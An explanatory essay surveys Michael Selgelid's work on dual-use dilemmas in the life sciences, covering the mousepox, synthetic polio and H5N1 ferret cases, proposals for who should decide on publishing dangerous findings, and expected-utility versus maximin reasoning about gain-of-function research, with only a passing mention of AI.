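# Michael Selgelid on the ethics of dual-use research, and its extension to AI

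## What a dual-use dilemma is, and who answers for misuse

Michael Selgelid is a bioethicist and moral philosopher who writes on infectious disease, biotechnology and public health. Much of his work concerns the dual-use dilemma. Scientists, and the people who fund, publish or regulate them, face this dilemma when the same research could do good but could also do serious harm in the wrong hands. Nuclear physicists faced it before biologists did, but Selgelid writes mostly about biology, where the same discovery is often both useful and dangerous. Knowing how a virus gets past a vaccine, for example, can help one laboratory improve the vaccine and another build a weapon.

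Selgelid has a bachelor's degree in biomedical engineering from Duke University and a doctorate in philosophy from the University of California, San Diego, according to ANU Press's author page, *Michael J. Selgelid*. His doctoral supervisor was the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher. After a lectureship in bioethics at the University of Sydney, he moved to the Australian National University in Canberra. He was a senior research fellow there at the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics, head of a World Health Organization (WHO) centre for bioethics and deputy director of the National Centre for Biosecurity, according to Carnegie Council's *Michael Selgelid*. He later directed the Centre for Human Bioethics at Monash University in Melbourne, which is now the Monash Bioethics Centre. Its present director is John Gardner, according to the centre's *About Us* page.

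### The mousepox experiment

The standard example dates from 2001. Australian scientists were altering a mild mousepox virus to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, which periodically overrun parts of the country. The altered virus was lethal, even to mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox or had been vaccinated against it. The scientists published the result and their methods in the *Journal of Virology*.

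The alarm was about smallpox, a related virus that, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, killed more people in the twentieth century than all wars combined. Vaccination was then the only defence against smallpox, and the same kind of change might let that virus get past the vaccine too. The danger was real but not immediate, because anyone trying this would first need the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two secure facilities. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise alter a contagious virus in a similar way without considering what it could create.

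### Miller and Selgelid's account

Selgelid worked out his view of such cases with Seumas Miller, the first director of the Canberra ethics centre. In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) use mousepox as their opening example because nobody involved meant any harm. The scientists should have done the work because it might have controlled a plague of mice, but they should not have done it because it might help someone make a more dangerous form of smallpox. Springer published the study as a book with the same title a year later (Miller and Selgelid 2008). The book's abstract describes it as the first book-length treatment by professional ethicists of a subject that had mostly been discussed by scientists and security experts.

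The "dual" in dual use refers to two sets of users. Original users do the research or apply it as the researchers intended, while secondary users apply it for some other purpose. Miller and Selgelid distinguish this from the older contrast between civilian and military uses, which does not correspond to good and bad uses. A drug company that released a pathogen to sell more of the remedy would have a wicked civilian purpose, while military research on protection against an enemy's weapon could be ethical.

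They start from a presumption in favour of research. Knowledge is good in itself and useful for other things, and freedom of inquiry is a human good too, so research in biology is permissible unless something special about it counts against it. Research whose ultimate purpose is to stockpile or use biological weapons is impermissible, and they do not treat that as a dilemma at all. The hard cases lie between, and to find them Miller and Selgelid borrow a list of "experiments of concern" from a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. The council's seven kinds of experiment would:

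- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- change the range of species it infects;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Miller and Selgelid suggest four further categories: sequencing the genomes of pathogens, synthesising pathogens, any experiment with the smallpox virus, and attempts to recover past pathogens. Experiments on the list warrant closer scrutiny. Some will turn out to be permissible under strict safety and security conditions, and others will not.

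For the closer look, they suggest a rough measure of a research programme's danger, which is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, for instance in lives lost. On this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is as dangerous as a one-in-ten chance of ten thousand, because each amounts to a thousand expected deaths. The estimate needs biologists to judge whether an experiment is likely to produce something dangerous, security specialists to judge whether anyone is likely to weaponise it, and public health experts to judge how many people an attack would hurt. The danger is then weighed against the expected benefits.

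Miller and Selgelid acknowledge that the first number is unreliable. Arguably nobody could have predicted that work on a mouse contraceptive would suggest a way to make vaccine-resistant smallpox. Terrorists and security services also react to each other, so the probabilities change. Miller and Selgelid also concede that adding up consequences may leave out things that matter morally, such as the rights of people now living.

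Their more original suggestion, which they call "designing-in ethics", is to avoid the weighing where possible by looking for a third option when both options in a dilemma are bad. Instead of publishing a dangerous result or suppressing it, a journal might publish it in a form that only people with security clearance could replicate. Licensing laboratories and machines that synthesise DNA would reduce the opportunities for misuse without interfering with the research. Licensing is the better example, because limited publication only reduces the trade-off. Other scientists still lose the chance to check the result, and Miller and Selgelid report that defenders of full publication regard replication as essential to science.

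### How much research counts

The bioethicist David Resnik thought the article was excellent on policy, but in *What is “Dual Use” Research?* (2008) he objects that Miller and Selgelid never clearly define “dual use”. He adds that a definition can be too narrow or too broad. One confined to certain microbes and chemicals would miss work like a 2005 mathematical model of how an attacker might contaminate the US milk supply. That paper involved no dangerous organism, but it worried the US health department enough that the department asked the journal not to publish it. A very broad definition would burden harmless science with paperwork.

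The complaint is a little harsh on Miller and Selgelid, who do distinguish several senses of the term, but it is fair on the point that matters for oversight. They distinguish between purposes and between users, but don't specify how likely or how serious a misuse must be for research to count as dual-use.

Resnik found the same gap in the definition from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research. Under that definition, research is "dual-use research of concern" if one can reasonably anticipate that others could directly misapply its results to pose a threat. Resnik asks whether "reasonably anticipate" means a 5% chance or a 10% chance, and whether a threat means one death or a hundred. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* quotes another version of the definition, which refers to a "significant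 threat with broad potential consequences". This wording helps clarify how serious the threat must be, but not how likely.

John Forge, a philosopher of science in Sydney, took up Resnik's challenge in *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”* (Forge 2009). He argues that the mere possibility of a bad use is never enough to make an item dual use. There must be a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that it will end up in an improvised one, and weapons must not have been its main purpose. Whether an item is dual use therefore depends on the time and place. Scissors are dual use between the airport security check and the baggage hall, but not in a kitchen. This definition is sensible, but it relies on "sufficiently" as the earlier one relied on "reasonably", and Forge offers it as provisional.

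A few years later, in his introduction to Rappert and Selgelid (2013), *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, Selgelid granted that almost any knowledge can serve good and bad purposes, and confined his discussion to research of concern, where misuse could be catastrophic. This addresses the worry about red tape, but it limits the category by how bad the harm would be and leaves open how probable it must be, so part of Resnik's question remains unanswered. Two years later, the American microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) judged in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the concept had failed to mark out which research needs extra scrutiny.

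### Double effect and other people's wrongdoing

In a clear dual-use case, the scientist means well and somebody else does the harm. Selgelid and the sociologist Brian Rappert edited a 2013 volume in which one of the main questions is whether this frees the scientist of responsibility. In it, the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke approaches the question through the doctrine of double effect, a principle about acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. The doctrine comes from Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence, in which the defender intends to save a life and foresees the attacker's death without intending it.

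Uniacke's chapter uses the example of a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. The driver can swerve to avoid oncoming traffic and a group of children, but may then hit a pedestrian. The doctrine of double effect permits the swerve if it meets four conditions, and the same test can be applied to publishing the mousepox paper.

The act must be good or at least neutral in itself. Swerving a car is neutral, and publishing a scientific paper is normally good.

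The agent must not intend the bad effect. One test is whether the agent's plan would still succeed if the bad effect never happened. The driver could miss the pedestrian and still succeed, and the mousepox group loses nothing if no one ever makes a weapon.

The good effect must come from the act itself, not from the bad effect. This rules out using a bystander as a human shield to save others. Pest control in Australia does not depend on anyone releasing smallpox, so the paper also meets this condition.

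Finally, the good effect must be important enough to justify the bad one. The driver may swerve to save several people but not to save a dog.

Nearly all well-meant research meets the first three conditions, so whether it is permissible usually depends on the fourth, which requires weighing good against harm much as Miller and Selgelid had already proposed. The fourth condition is also harder to apply to research than to cars. In the usual cases of double effect, the harm is direct and either certain or highly probable, whereas in a dual-use case it is a possibility of unknown size and happens only if another person chooses to cause it. Uniacke concludes that dual-use dilemmas are not typical cases of double effect.

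Uniacke does not conclude that the other person's choice clears the scientist of responsibility. Her closest parallel is a bartender who takes care but knows that sooner or later some customer will drive home drunk and perhaps kill someone. She contrasts this with a person who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a family is hiding, although the Gestapo threatens to kill a hostage. The bartender supplies the drink, whereas the person who refuses gives the killers nothing they need. Uniacke concludes from such cases that people are responsible for another's wrongdoing if they could reasonably foresee it and their own act supplied the means or the opportunity. Being responsible in this sense means having to take the harm into account beforehand and justify the act afterwards. It also brings a stronger duty to try to prevent the harm than a bystander has.

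On Uniacke's account, the mousepox scientists' responsibility begins with their decision to publish, because only then are both conditions met. They were looking for a contraceptive and could hardly have foreseen the result of the experiment. Once they had it, they could foresee a misuse, and publication would supply at least some of the means. The doctrine also requires an agent to obtain the good effect without the bad one wherever possible, which comes close to making Miller and Selgelid's search for a third option an obligation.

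### Whether science may ignore its uses

Many scientists have held a simpler view. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atomic bomb, said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead with it and argue later about what to do with it. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this attitude scientific isolationism, the view that people may make decisions about science without morally appraising how others are likely to use the results. It differs from the claim that governments should leave scientists free, because a scientist with complete legal freedom still has to decide how to use that freedom.

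Thomas Douglas, an Oxford philosopher, starts with the presumption that people who produce knowledge should consider how it might be misused, because knowledge is a tool like any other. We expect arms makers to think about who will use their weapons, and sellers of chemicals to think about illegal drug laboratories.

One reply is that knowledge has value in itself. Douglas can accept that, because the reply works only if this value outweighs everything else, which would mean that governments should support hospitals and schools only insofar as they help science. Another reply is that nobody can predict how others will use a discovery. But a government deciding whether to sell arms to rebels in a civil war also has to guess how they will be used, and few people would excuse it from trying to predict this.

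Individual scientists can also reply that if they hold back, someone else will soon do the work. Douglas responds with the example of the researchers who made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, they and others in the field agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted a year. A delay of that length could give regulators time to act. But this was one case in a small field whose members could easily reach an agreement, so it shows only that restraint can work.

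Douglas takes more seriously the argument for a division of moral labour. Just as lawyers fight for their clients and leave the fairness of the system to others, perhaps scientists should pursue the truth and leave the assessment of misuse to specialist bodies, which could do it better and more efficiently. Douglas replies that this arrangement excuses scientists only if the specialist bodies do their share, and in 2014 they mostly did not. Ethics committees looked at how researchers treated their human subjects, and most funders did not consider misuse. He adds that even under an ideal arrangement, scientists should check for misuse where the risk is clear and severe, since such checks would be rare and quick and might prevent a disaster. Scientists may therefore ignore the uses of their work most of the time, but dual-use dilemmas arise in just those cases where they should check, so the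 exemption does not cover them.

### Whether "dilemma" is the right word

In *From Cases to Capacity?*, Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout (2014) make a complaint close to Douglas's point about missing institutions. They quote Miller and Selgelid's definition and think the whole vocabulary of dilemmas misleads policymakers. They accept that this vocabulary is useful for teaching scientists, but say that scientists seldom experience anything like a dilemma. Most either fail to notice the potential for misuse or regard it as somebody else's business.

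That is probably true, but it weakens Miller and Selgelid's claim less than it seems to. They say that researchers *face* a dilemma, and people can face one without noticing it. If few scientists notice it, that is a reason for better training and outside review.

The second charge is stronger. A dilemma is a choice about one experiment or one paper, and a system that waits for such choices never considers whether a whole line of research should go ahead. Edwards and colleagues use the bird flu work as their test case. In late 2011 the NSABB advised leaving some details out of the two papers. The board had identified and resolved the dilemma, which should have settled the matter. Instead, the editor of *Science* set conditions, the WHO worried about the effect on international agreements for sharing virus samples, newspapers took up the story, and leading researchers disputed the board's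 technical judgement. In *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, Williams-Jones (2026) similarly criticises bioethical debates about AI, particularly where it involves health data or biological research, for habitually focusing on researchers' intentions, which capture only a small part of where responsibility lies.

Selgelid's writing partly addresses this. The 2007 article treats the dilemma as one for governments as well as researchers, and his 2013 introduction spreads the decisions across individual scientists, their institutions, professional societies, publishers, national governments and international bodies such as the WHO. He does not say there who should make the final decision when they disagree, as the board, the journals and the WHO did over bird flu.

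## Who should decide whether dangerous findings are published

Selgelid had taken up the question of who decides a few years earlier, though only for publication. In *A Tale of Two Studies*, a 2007 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, he discusses the mousepox paper alongside a 2002 paper in *Science*. Researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook had built a live polio virus by joining strands of mail-order DNA, using a map of the virus's genome from the internet. The virus paralysed and killed mice. The researchers said they had made it to warn that terrorists might be able to make a biological weapon without a natural sample of the virus.

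The two papers are more worrying together than separately. To use the mousepox method against people, an attacker would need smallpox virus, and Selgelid thought that techniques like the polio team's might one day produce it.

Selgelid argues in the article that some research should stay unpublished because its risk to security and public health is greater than the benefit of openness. The US National Research Council proposed in its 2004 report that scientists themselves should judge which research is too dangerous to publish. Selgelid says that scientists are not in a position to know, and that the government alone cannot be trusted to balance the interests at stake.

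Miller and Selgelid defended the first step that same year with an imaginary case in which a researcher stumbles on an easy way to make a microbe as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. They would have the researcher share the finding in confidence with people who could develop a vaccine or treatment, and hold back publication at least until that was widely available. It is hard to disagree, because they stipulate that publication would do far more harm than good. With a real paper, somebody has to weigh the harms and benefits before deciding whether to publish.

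Ian Ramshaw, one of the mousepox scientists, thought it was too late to control publication because journals already contained plenty of information for anyone determined to cause devastation. Miller and Selgelid reply that the next discovery may be worse than anything in print. They add that a dangerous fact buried in the literature is less useful to an attacker than an explanation of how to use it as a weapon.

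### The case against leaving it to scientists

By 2007 self-government was already the practice. In a 2003 joint statement, the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other journals had said they would screen papers for security problems, and modify or reject a paper if the harm of publishing it outweighed the benefit. In *Governance of dual-use research*, published in the WHO's *Bulletin*, Selgelid (2009) gives three reasons to doubt that self-government is wise.

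Selgelid first points out that the danger of the mousepox paper depends partly on whether anyone outside the two official facilities has smallpox virus, for instance from old Soviet weapons stocks. Any detailed information about that is classified and held by intelligence and security experts. So the scientists and editors who decided to publish lacked a fact they needed, and no training in ethics or security would have given it to them.

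This is the best of his three reasons, though it is stronger for some papers than for others. The polio team's ingredients were sold openly, so assessing the risk depended much less on secret information about who held which materials. But judging whether any group wanted to make the virus would still have required security intelligence that virologists don't have.

Selgelid's second reason is that scientists have a conflict of interest, because they need publications to advance their careers. His third is that neither science nor security should have absolute priority, and people who do science for a living will probably give science too much weight. This is a plausible guess based on their occupation, but he offers no survey or other evidence for it.

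The nearest thing to evidence in the article is the case of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed between 20 and 100 million people. In 2005 scientists reconstructed the virus by methods similar to the polio team's and submitted the work to *Science*. The NSABB reviewed the paper and voted unanimously in favour of publication. The journal's editor-in-chief, Donald Kennedy, then wrote that he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

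Kennedy's remark shows that the final decision was the editor's. Sending a paper to the board was voluntary, and the board's advice had no legal force. The episode is weaker evidence that scientists use this power badly, because the board, whose job was to consider security, reached the same conclusion as the editor.

### The case against government

Selgelid makes nearly the same argument in reverse against letting officials decide. Because of their jobs, bureaucrats and security experts will probably favour security over science. They may also be unable to judge a study's scientific importance, and so may not know what they give up by suppressing it. He also worries that censoring science would be one more loss of liberty in the name of the "war on terrorism", and might threaten free speech more generally.

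Miller and Selgelid also suspect that officials might want dangerous research to continue in secret, which could lead other countries to suspect a weapons programme. They point out that the law already differed considerably between countries. The US government could classify findings only from research it had funded, except for nuclear weapons work and patent applications, while Australia's government could classify findings it had not funded.

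The symmetry is perhaps too neat, because it treats science and security as rivals. A 2013 proposal in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* sought to replace the dual-use dilemma with an optimisation problem across many values, among them scientific knowledge, public health, freedom of inquiry and limits on government power. Selgelid commented briefly on that problem and on the value of security in *Biodefense and dual-use research* (Selgelid 2013). A year earlier he had defined security as the "protection of valuable things against loss", and he repeats the definition in *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016). Science is one of those valuable things, and a pandemic would disrupt laboratories too. On this definition, an official who cares only about stopping attacks is also mistaken about security.

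### Five ways to divide the decision

If neither group should decide alone, somebody has to design a body or a procedure that combines them. Miller and Selgelid's 2007 article sets out five options, running from complete freedom for the scientist to complete control by the state. For university research they come to this:

| Option | Who permits the research | Who permits publication | Licensing, staff security checks and training |
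|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual scientist | The researcher | Researchers and editors | None required |
| 2. Institutions | Biosafety committees | Researchers and editors | Voluntary training only |
| 3. Institutions and government | Biosafety committees | Researchers and editors | Compulsory |
| 4. Independent authority | The authority, after screening by committees | The authority, after screening by committees | Compulsory |
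| 5. Government | Government | Government | Compulsory |

Every option except the first also includes compulsory rules on physical safety and security. Under options 2 and 3, companies and government laboratories would make their own decisions about research and publication.

Miller and Selgelid reject option 1 because scientists have not always governed themselves well. Their examples include the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service carried out unethical research on people with syphilis for forty years. They reject option 2 because it lacks the licensing and security checks of option 3 and has no offsetting advantage. They reject option 5 because it gives too little weight to freedom of inquiry. They find options 3 and 4 acceptable and see no decisive reason to prefer either until someone has worked out the details.

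This is an odd place for Selgelid to stop, because option 3 leaves publication with researchers and editors, whose judgement he distrusts in his own two articles. Miller and Selgelid also admit that the conflicts of interest would remain. His objections support option 4, under which an authority made up of scientists, ethicists and security experts would rule only on the hard cases that local committees passed up to it. Its members would have the highest feasible clearance so that they could see the classified information, and no single profession's values would dominate.

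The authority might lead scientists to avoid whole subjects, because it would rule on publication after the work was done, and few people want to spend years on a result they may not be able to publish. Some of the work they avoid could be on vaccines and other defences. Miller and Selgelid suggest medals or money as substitute rewards, but these seem unlikely to satisfy a young researcher who needs a job.

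Germany later faced much the same choice. Its Ethics Council, an independent body that advises parliament and the government, recommended a national law on dual-use research of concern. The National Academy of Sciences and the main research funder preferred self-control by scientists, partly through the committees that already review medical research on human subjects. In *The dual use of research ethics committees*, Salloch (2018) concludes that biosecurity reaches beyond the scientific community and that Germany needs both self-control and legal oversight. She describes committees that usually include a medical ethicist, three clinicians, someone qualified as a judge and someone with expertise in statistics, but no security specialist, which supports Selgelid's point about expertise.

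Whoever decides could also use limited publication, Miller and Selgelid's compromise between full publication and none. They suggest it for findings that someone could use directly to cause harm, such as those in the mousepox and 1918 papers, but not for findings that would need much more research first. They concede that it fails when the idea itself is the dangerous part and any skilled reader could work out the method.

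### The bird flu papers

The United States had a chance to try this compromise with the H5N1 ferret studies of 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, wanted to know whether the virus could evolve in nature to spread between people and start a pandemic. They used ferrets because ferrets are the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both laboratories, according to Imperiale (2012).

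In late 2011 the NSABB advised that the papers should appear without their detailed methods. According to the National Academies, it feared that full publication would help some person, organisation or government develop similar viruses for harmful purposes. The Science Media Centre's *Bioweapons* (2011) reported that both teams reluctantly agreed. That counts a little against Selgelid's point about careers, since the scientists accepted a restriction on papers that mattered greatly to their careers. But the request came from the government that was funding their work, so their agreement doesn't clearly show what they would have done on their own.

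Selgelid argued for restriction in an opinion piece, *Censorship of Science is Acceptable when Lives are at Stake*, published in the *Sydney Morning Herald* on 26 December 2011. He argued, among other things, that new influenza viruses could evolve along different paths from those in the experiments. A reply in The Conversation the next month accepted this, but argued that the mutations in question were already known to give the virus an advantage and so were likely to become common. It also argued that censorship came too late, because Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta in September and a competent scientist could work out the missing methods from the clues already available.

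Other scientists agreed that withholding the details would achieve little. Wendy Barclay, an influenza virologist at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that anyone with a reasonable knowledge of the field could probably guess the mutations. She also asked who would qualify to see the restricted version and who would choose them. In a comment described by BioMed Central (2012), Peter Doherty and Paul Thomas thought full publication would add little to a "vanishingly small" risk of an attack with influenza.

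There is some tension in this position, because if every expert could guess the mutations, the laboratories that track influenza could too, and had less to gain from seeing them in print. The reply in The Conversation says that the new work was valuable because it confirmed which mutations matter. Confirmation is a real benefit, but it would also help an attacker. Barclay's argument is stronger, because she wanted the technical details so that other experts could check how robust the results were.

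On 30 March 2012 the NSABB changed its advice and approved publishing revised versions of both papers in full. The vote was unanimous on one and 12 to 6 on the other, as Nicholas Evans recounts in *Great Expectations*. Both papers appeared that year. In May, Miller and Selgelid gave a public lecture on the experiments in Canberra. The Australasian Association of Philosophy's announcement, *Ferret Flu Experiments, Ethics and the Dual Use Problem* (2012), called the experiments a "paradigm example" of dual-use research. The panel included Ramshaw and an analyst from the Office of National Assessments, an Australian intelligence agency, which is roughly the mix of people that option 4 calls for.

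The decision to publish in full rested on a judgement that the benefits outweighed the risks. Supporters expected the papers to help health agencies spot a dangerous strain early and to help manufacturers prepare vaccines. Selgelid doubts both benefits in a 2013 chapter, and repeats his points in his 2016 article. He argues that spotting a pandemic strain early might not make much difference, because the 2009 swine flu pandemic showed that little can be done to contain such a strain once it has emerged. He also argues that, given how the vaccine industry works, companies were unlikely to develop and stockpile a vaccine against a strain that did not yet exist.

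His article also reports the other side's replies. Anthony Fauci, then director of the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, judged that the scientists had worked properly and "under the safest and most secure conditions". This answers people who feared an escape from the laboratory, but it doesn't address whether to publish the methods.

Arturo Casadevall, Michael Imperiale and a colleague replied that the experiments were the only way to show with certainty that H5N1 could spread from mammal to mammal. They added that the benefits of such knowledge are hard to predict and may take a long time to arrive. That is a good argument for doing the experiments but not for publishing the full papers, because the redacted versions would have announced the same discovery. To defend full publication, they would need to show that science suffers when only selected colleagues can repeat the work.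 Evans thinks appeals to scientific freedom are not enough to rule out censorship in this case. According to Salloch's summary, he also argues that scientists can often confirm a result without full openness about its dangerous parts.

Imperiale and Casadevall have a sharper reply to critics who say that results in ferrets may not carry over to humans. They say this is as much a reason to doubt the risks as to doubt the benefits. They are right about ferrets, but their reply doesn't answer Selgelid's doubts about the benefits, which concern vaccine companies and the limits of containment. Those doubts don't apply equally to the risks, because an attacker doesn't need a vaccine industry or a working surveillance system.

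### Whether publication is the right place to decide

The bird flu case is awkward for Selgelid's preferred kind of solution as well as for his opponents. A board with legal power would have made the outcome binding, but the judgement would have been just as hard. The NSABB had the security expertise that he thought journals lacked, yet it reversed its advice in little more than three months, and a third of the members who voted on one paper opposed the new advice.

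Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) conclude in *Antipodal Biosecurity* that publication is probably the least practical stage at which to regulate, since scientists discuss their results in many places before publishing them. They would have governments review research as a condition of funding it. The burden looks small, since fewer than 800 of the more than 50,000 projects that the NIH funded each year involved the agents covered by US policy, and the agency classed ten as dual-use research of concern. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the most worrying gain-of-function research, which means experiments intended or expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent.

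The US government adopted rules of this kind in 2012, and in 2014 it paused funding for some of these experiments. Review at the funding stage suits work like the ferret studies, where the researchers set out to make a virus more transmissible. It would probably have missed the mousepox experiment, because the application would have described a contraceptive for mice. Miller and Selgelid's option 4 allows for this by requiring scientists to report dangerous results they come across. Somebody would therefore still have to decide what to do with the paper, even with good review at the start.

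## Weighing possible misuse against benefit

Reviewers of a proposal or a finished paper need some way to judge when the benefits justify the risk. The US government adopted a funding policy for H5N1 experiments in 2013. In October 2014 it went further and paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The ferret studies had alarmed many people, and government laboratories had recently had accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1. The argument had widened from biosecurity (protection against theft and deliberate misuse) to include biosafety (protection against accidents).

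During the pause, the government wanted the NSABB to advise on the design of a risk-benefit assessment and to provide a way to evaluate proposed experiments. A private firm would carry out the assessment, which would study how likely and how large the harms and benefits of the research were. The NIH commissioned an ethical analysis from Selgelid to help the board with both tasks, according to the agency's preface to his white paper. He was to review the ethical literature, examine existing methods of making such decisions and develop a framework for the board to consider. The journal version of the paper appeared in 2016.

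### What a risk-benefit assessment leaves open

Selgelid welcomed the assessment but doubted that it could settle policy. His first reason was uncertainty, and the accident estimates already in print differed widely. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used records of infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. They estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the top of both ranges, that is 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam ferret study, started from data they had used and calculated that a laboratory would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years.

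Most of the gap comes from Fouchier's allowance for his own precautions. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, describes experiments inside closed cabinets, staff who handle animals only in pairs, and vaccination of everyone against the strain in use. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, replied that a record without infections is weak evidence of safety. If laboratories have gone n years without an infection, the true yearly rate could still be as high as 3/n, so 300 years without one are compatible with an infection every century. They added that infections had occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in several countries, and that laboratories usually under-report them.

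Fouchier's precautions must reduce the risk, but no accident record could be long enough to confirm a figure like his. Gryphon Scientific, the firm that did the official assessment, later put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in US research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. The upper estimate is still fifty times the lower, and the range covers only accidents. The probability of deliberate misuse depends on what unknown people choose to do, and Selgelid thinks it may be impossible to estimate.

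The benefits were even harder to quantify. Gryphon's managing director told the NSABB in 2015 that the firm lacked the data to do so and would describe them in words instead. The board would therefore have to compare an estimated number of deaths with a description of possible vaccines.

Better data would help with all this, but not with Selgelid's other reason, which is that weighing requires value judgements. Two people could accept every figure in an assessment and still disagree about whether to fund the work, because they disagree about whether scientific knowledge is good in itself or only because it leads to things like better health. They could also disagree about how much a benefit in thirty years should count against a risk now, or how much extra weight a harm should get for being catastrophic.

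The same difficulty arises with security, which Selgelid defines as the protection of valuable things against loss in his chapter in *Ethics and Security Aspects of Infectious Disease Control*, a 2012 volume he edited with Christian Enemark. He calls security a "meta-value" because its worth depends on what it protects, such as health, liberty, equality or democracy. If security has no value beyond that, it would make no sense to give up more liberty or health than the extra security is expected to save. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, applies the definition to vaccines, whose purpose is to protect health against future loss. A ferret study that led to a better vaccine would therefore add to security as well as threaten it.

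### An invented H5N1 decision

Selgelid shows how much depends on the attitude to risk by making up a case in which all the numbers are known. If scientists refrain from a gain-of-function study of H5N1, there is a 10% chance that the virus evolves naturally into a pandemic strain and kills 100 million people, and a 90% chance that nothing happens. This comes to 10 million expected deaths. If they proceed, the study may lead to better control measures, but it may also cause a pandemic:

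| Outcome of proceeding | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic, no better control measures | 5% | 100 million | 5,000,000 |
| Natural pandemic, better control measures | 5% | 40 million | 2,000,000 |
| Accident or misuse, no better control measures | 0.6% | 100 million | 600,000 |
| Accident or misuse, better control measures | 0.4% | 40 million | 160,000 |
| Accident or misuse with a worse strain, no better control measures | 0.06% | 2.5 billion | 1,500,000 |
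| Accident or misuse with a worse strain, better control measures | 0.04% | 1 billion | 400,000 |
| No pandemic | 88.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 9,660,000 |

The study prevents 3 million expected deaths from natural pandemics and causes 2.66 million through accidents and misuse. Someone who maximises expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, would proceed, because proceeding leads to 9.66 million expected deaths and refraining leads to 10 million. Someone who follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would refrain, because the worst outcome of proceeding is 2.5 billion deaths, compared with 100 million for refraining.

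Small changes in the assumed probabilities would reverse the verdict in favour of proceeding. It reverses if the chance of the worst outcome rises from 0.06% to about 0.074%, with the chance of no pandemic lowered to match, or if the chance that the study improves control of a natural pandemic falls from 50% to about 44%. Real estimates of accident risk differ by far more than this, so nobody could use a calculation this close to justify a real experiment.

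### Problems with the decision rules

Selgelid thinks the expected utility rule is impractical here because it requires listing every possible outcome with its probability and value. He also thinks it may tolerate too much risk. For example, a die game might pay you $20,001 on any number from one to five but cost you $100,000 on a six. Each roll is worth 83 cents on average, yet almost anyone who isn't rich would be foolish to play.

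A defender of the rule can answer that this example counts dollars instead of utility. Losing a house hurts most families far more than winning $20,001 helps them, so the gamble has negative expected utility for them. The defender can give the same answer about H5N1, but it makes the calculation somewhat less persuasive. In that calculation, Selgelid treats 2.5 billion deaths as exactly 25 times as bad as 100 million. Anyone who thinks they are about a quarter worse than that, perhaps because societies might not recover, should refrain, and we can't determine whether that person is right through a risk-benefit assessment.

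In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's volume, Douglas examines how well the expected-value approach withstands criticism. In his example, research has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000, for an expected net loss of 2,500 lives. He accepts for the sake of argument that we have no common scale for everything that matters, that our probabilities are poor, and that people overestimate dangers they can easily picture. He proposes treating the result as an imperfect indicator. Committees could do the calculation for hard cases, while individual scientists follow simple rules of thumb.

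More fundamental objections are that people should perhaps be averse to risk, or that a harm a scientist only foresees should perhaps count for less than one the scientist intends. Douglas suggests that we could add weights for these, and that expected value should remain the default until someone gives a good argument for departing from it. That is reasonable when the difference between the options is large. But in Selgelid's example the difference is 3.4%, and expected value can't distinguish between options that close, given how imperfect an indicator Douglas admits it is.

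Maximin has the opposite fault, because it ignores how likely the worst outcomes are, how much they differ in severity, and what benefits we give up to avoid the worst one. Selgelid imagines a study that is very likely to bring enormous benefits and whose worst outcome is extremely improbable and only slightly worse than the worst outcome of doing nothing. Maximin would still rule it out. He also considers maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome, which is roughly how people behave when they buy lottery tickets. Maximax doesn't help with H5N1, because both options have the same best outcome, which is that nobody dies.

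He concludes that all three are legitimate aims whose weight depends on the circumstances. Maximin might matter most when the stakes are high, and expected utility when the stakes are low or people can repeat the gamble often enough for gains to make up for losses. This fits most people's intuitions, but people would then disagree about the weights instead.

### Whether precaution helps

Steve Clarke, a philosopher writing in the same volume as Douglas, separates three versions of the precautionary principle. The mildest, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify ignoring a serious threat. Another puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Both are compatible with weighing harms against benefits. Only the strong version replaces that weighing. It would stop any activity whose worst case is serious enough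 if there is even a small doubt about its safety.

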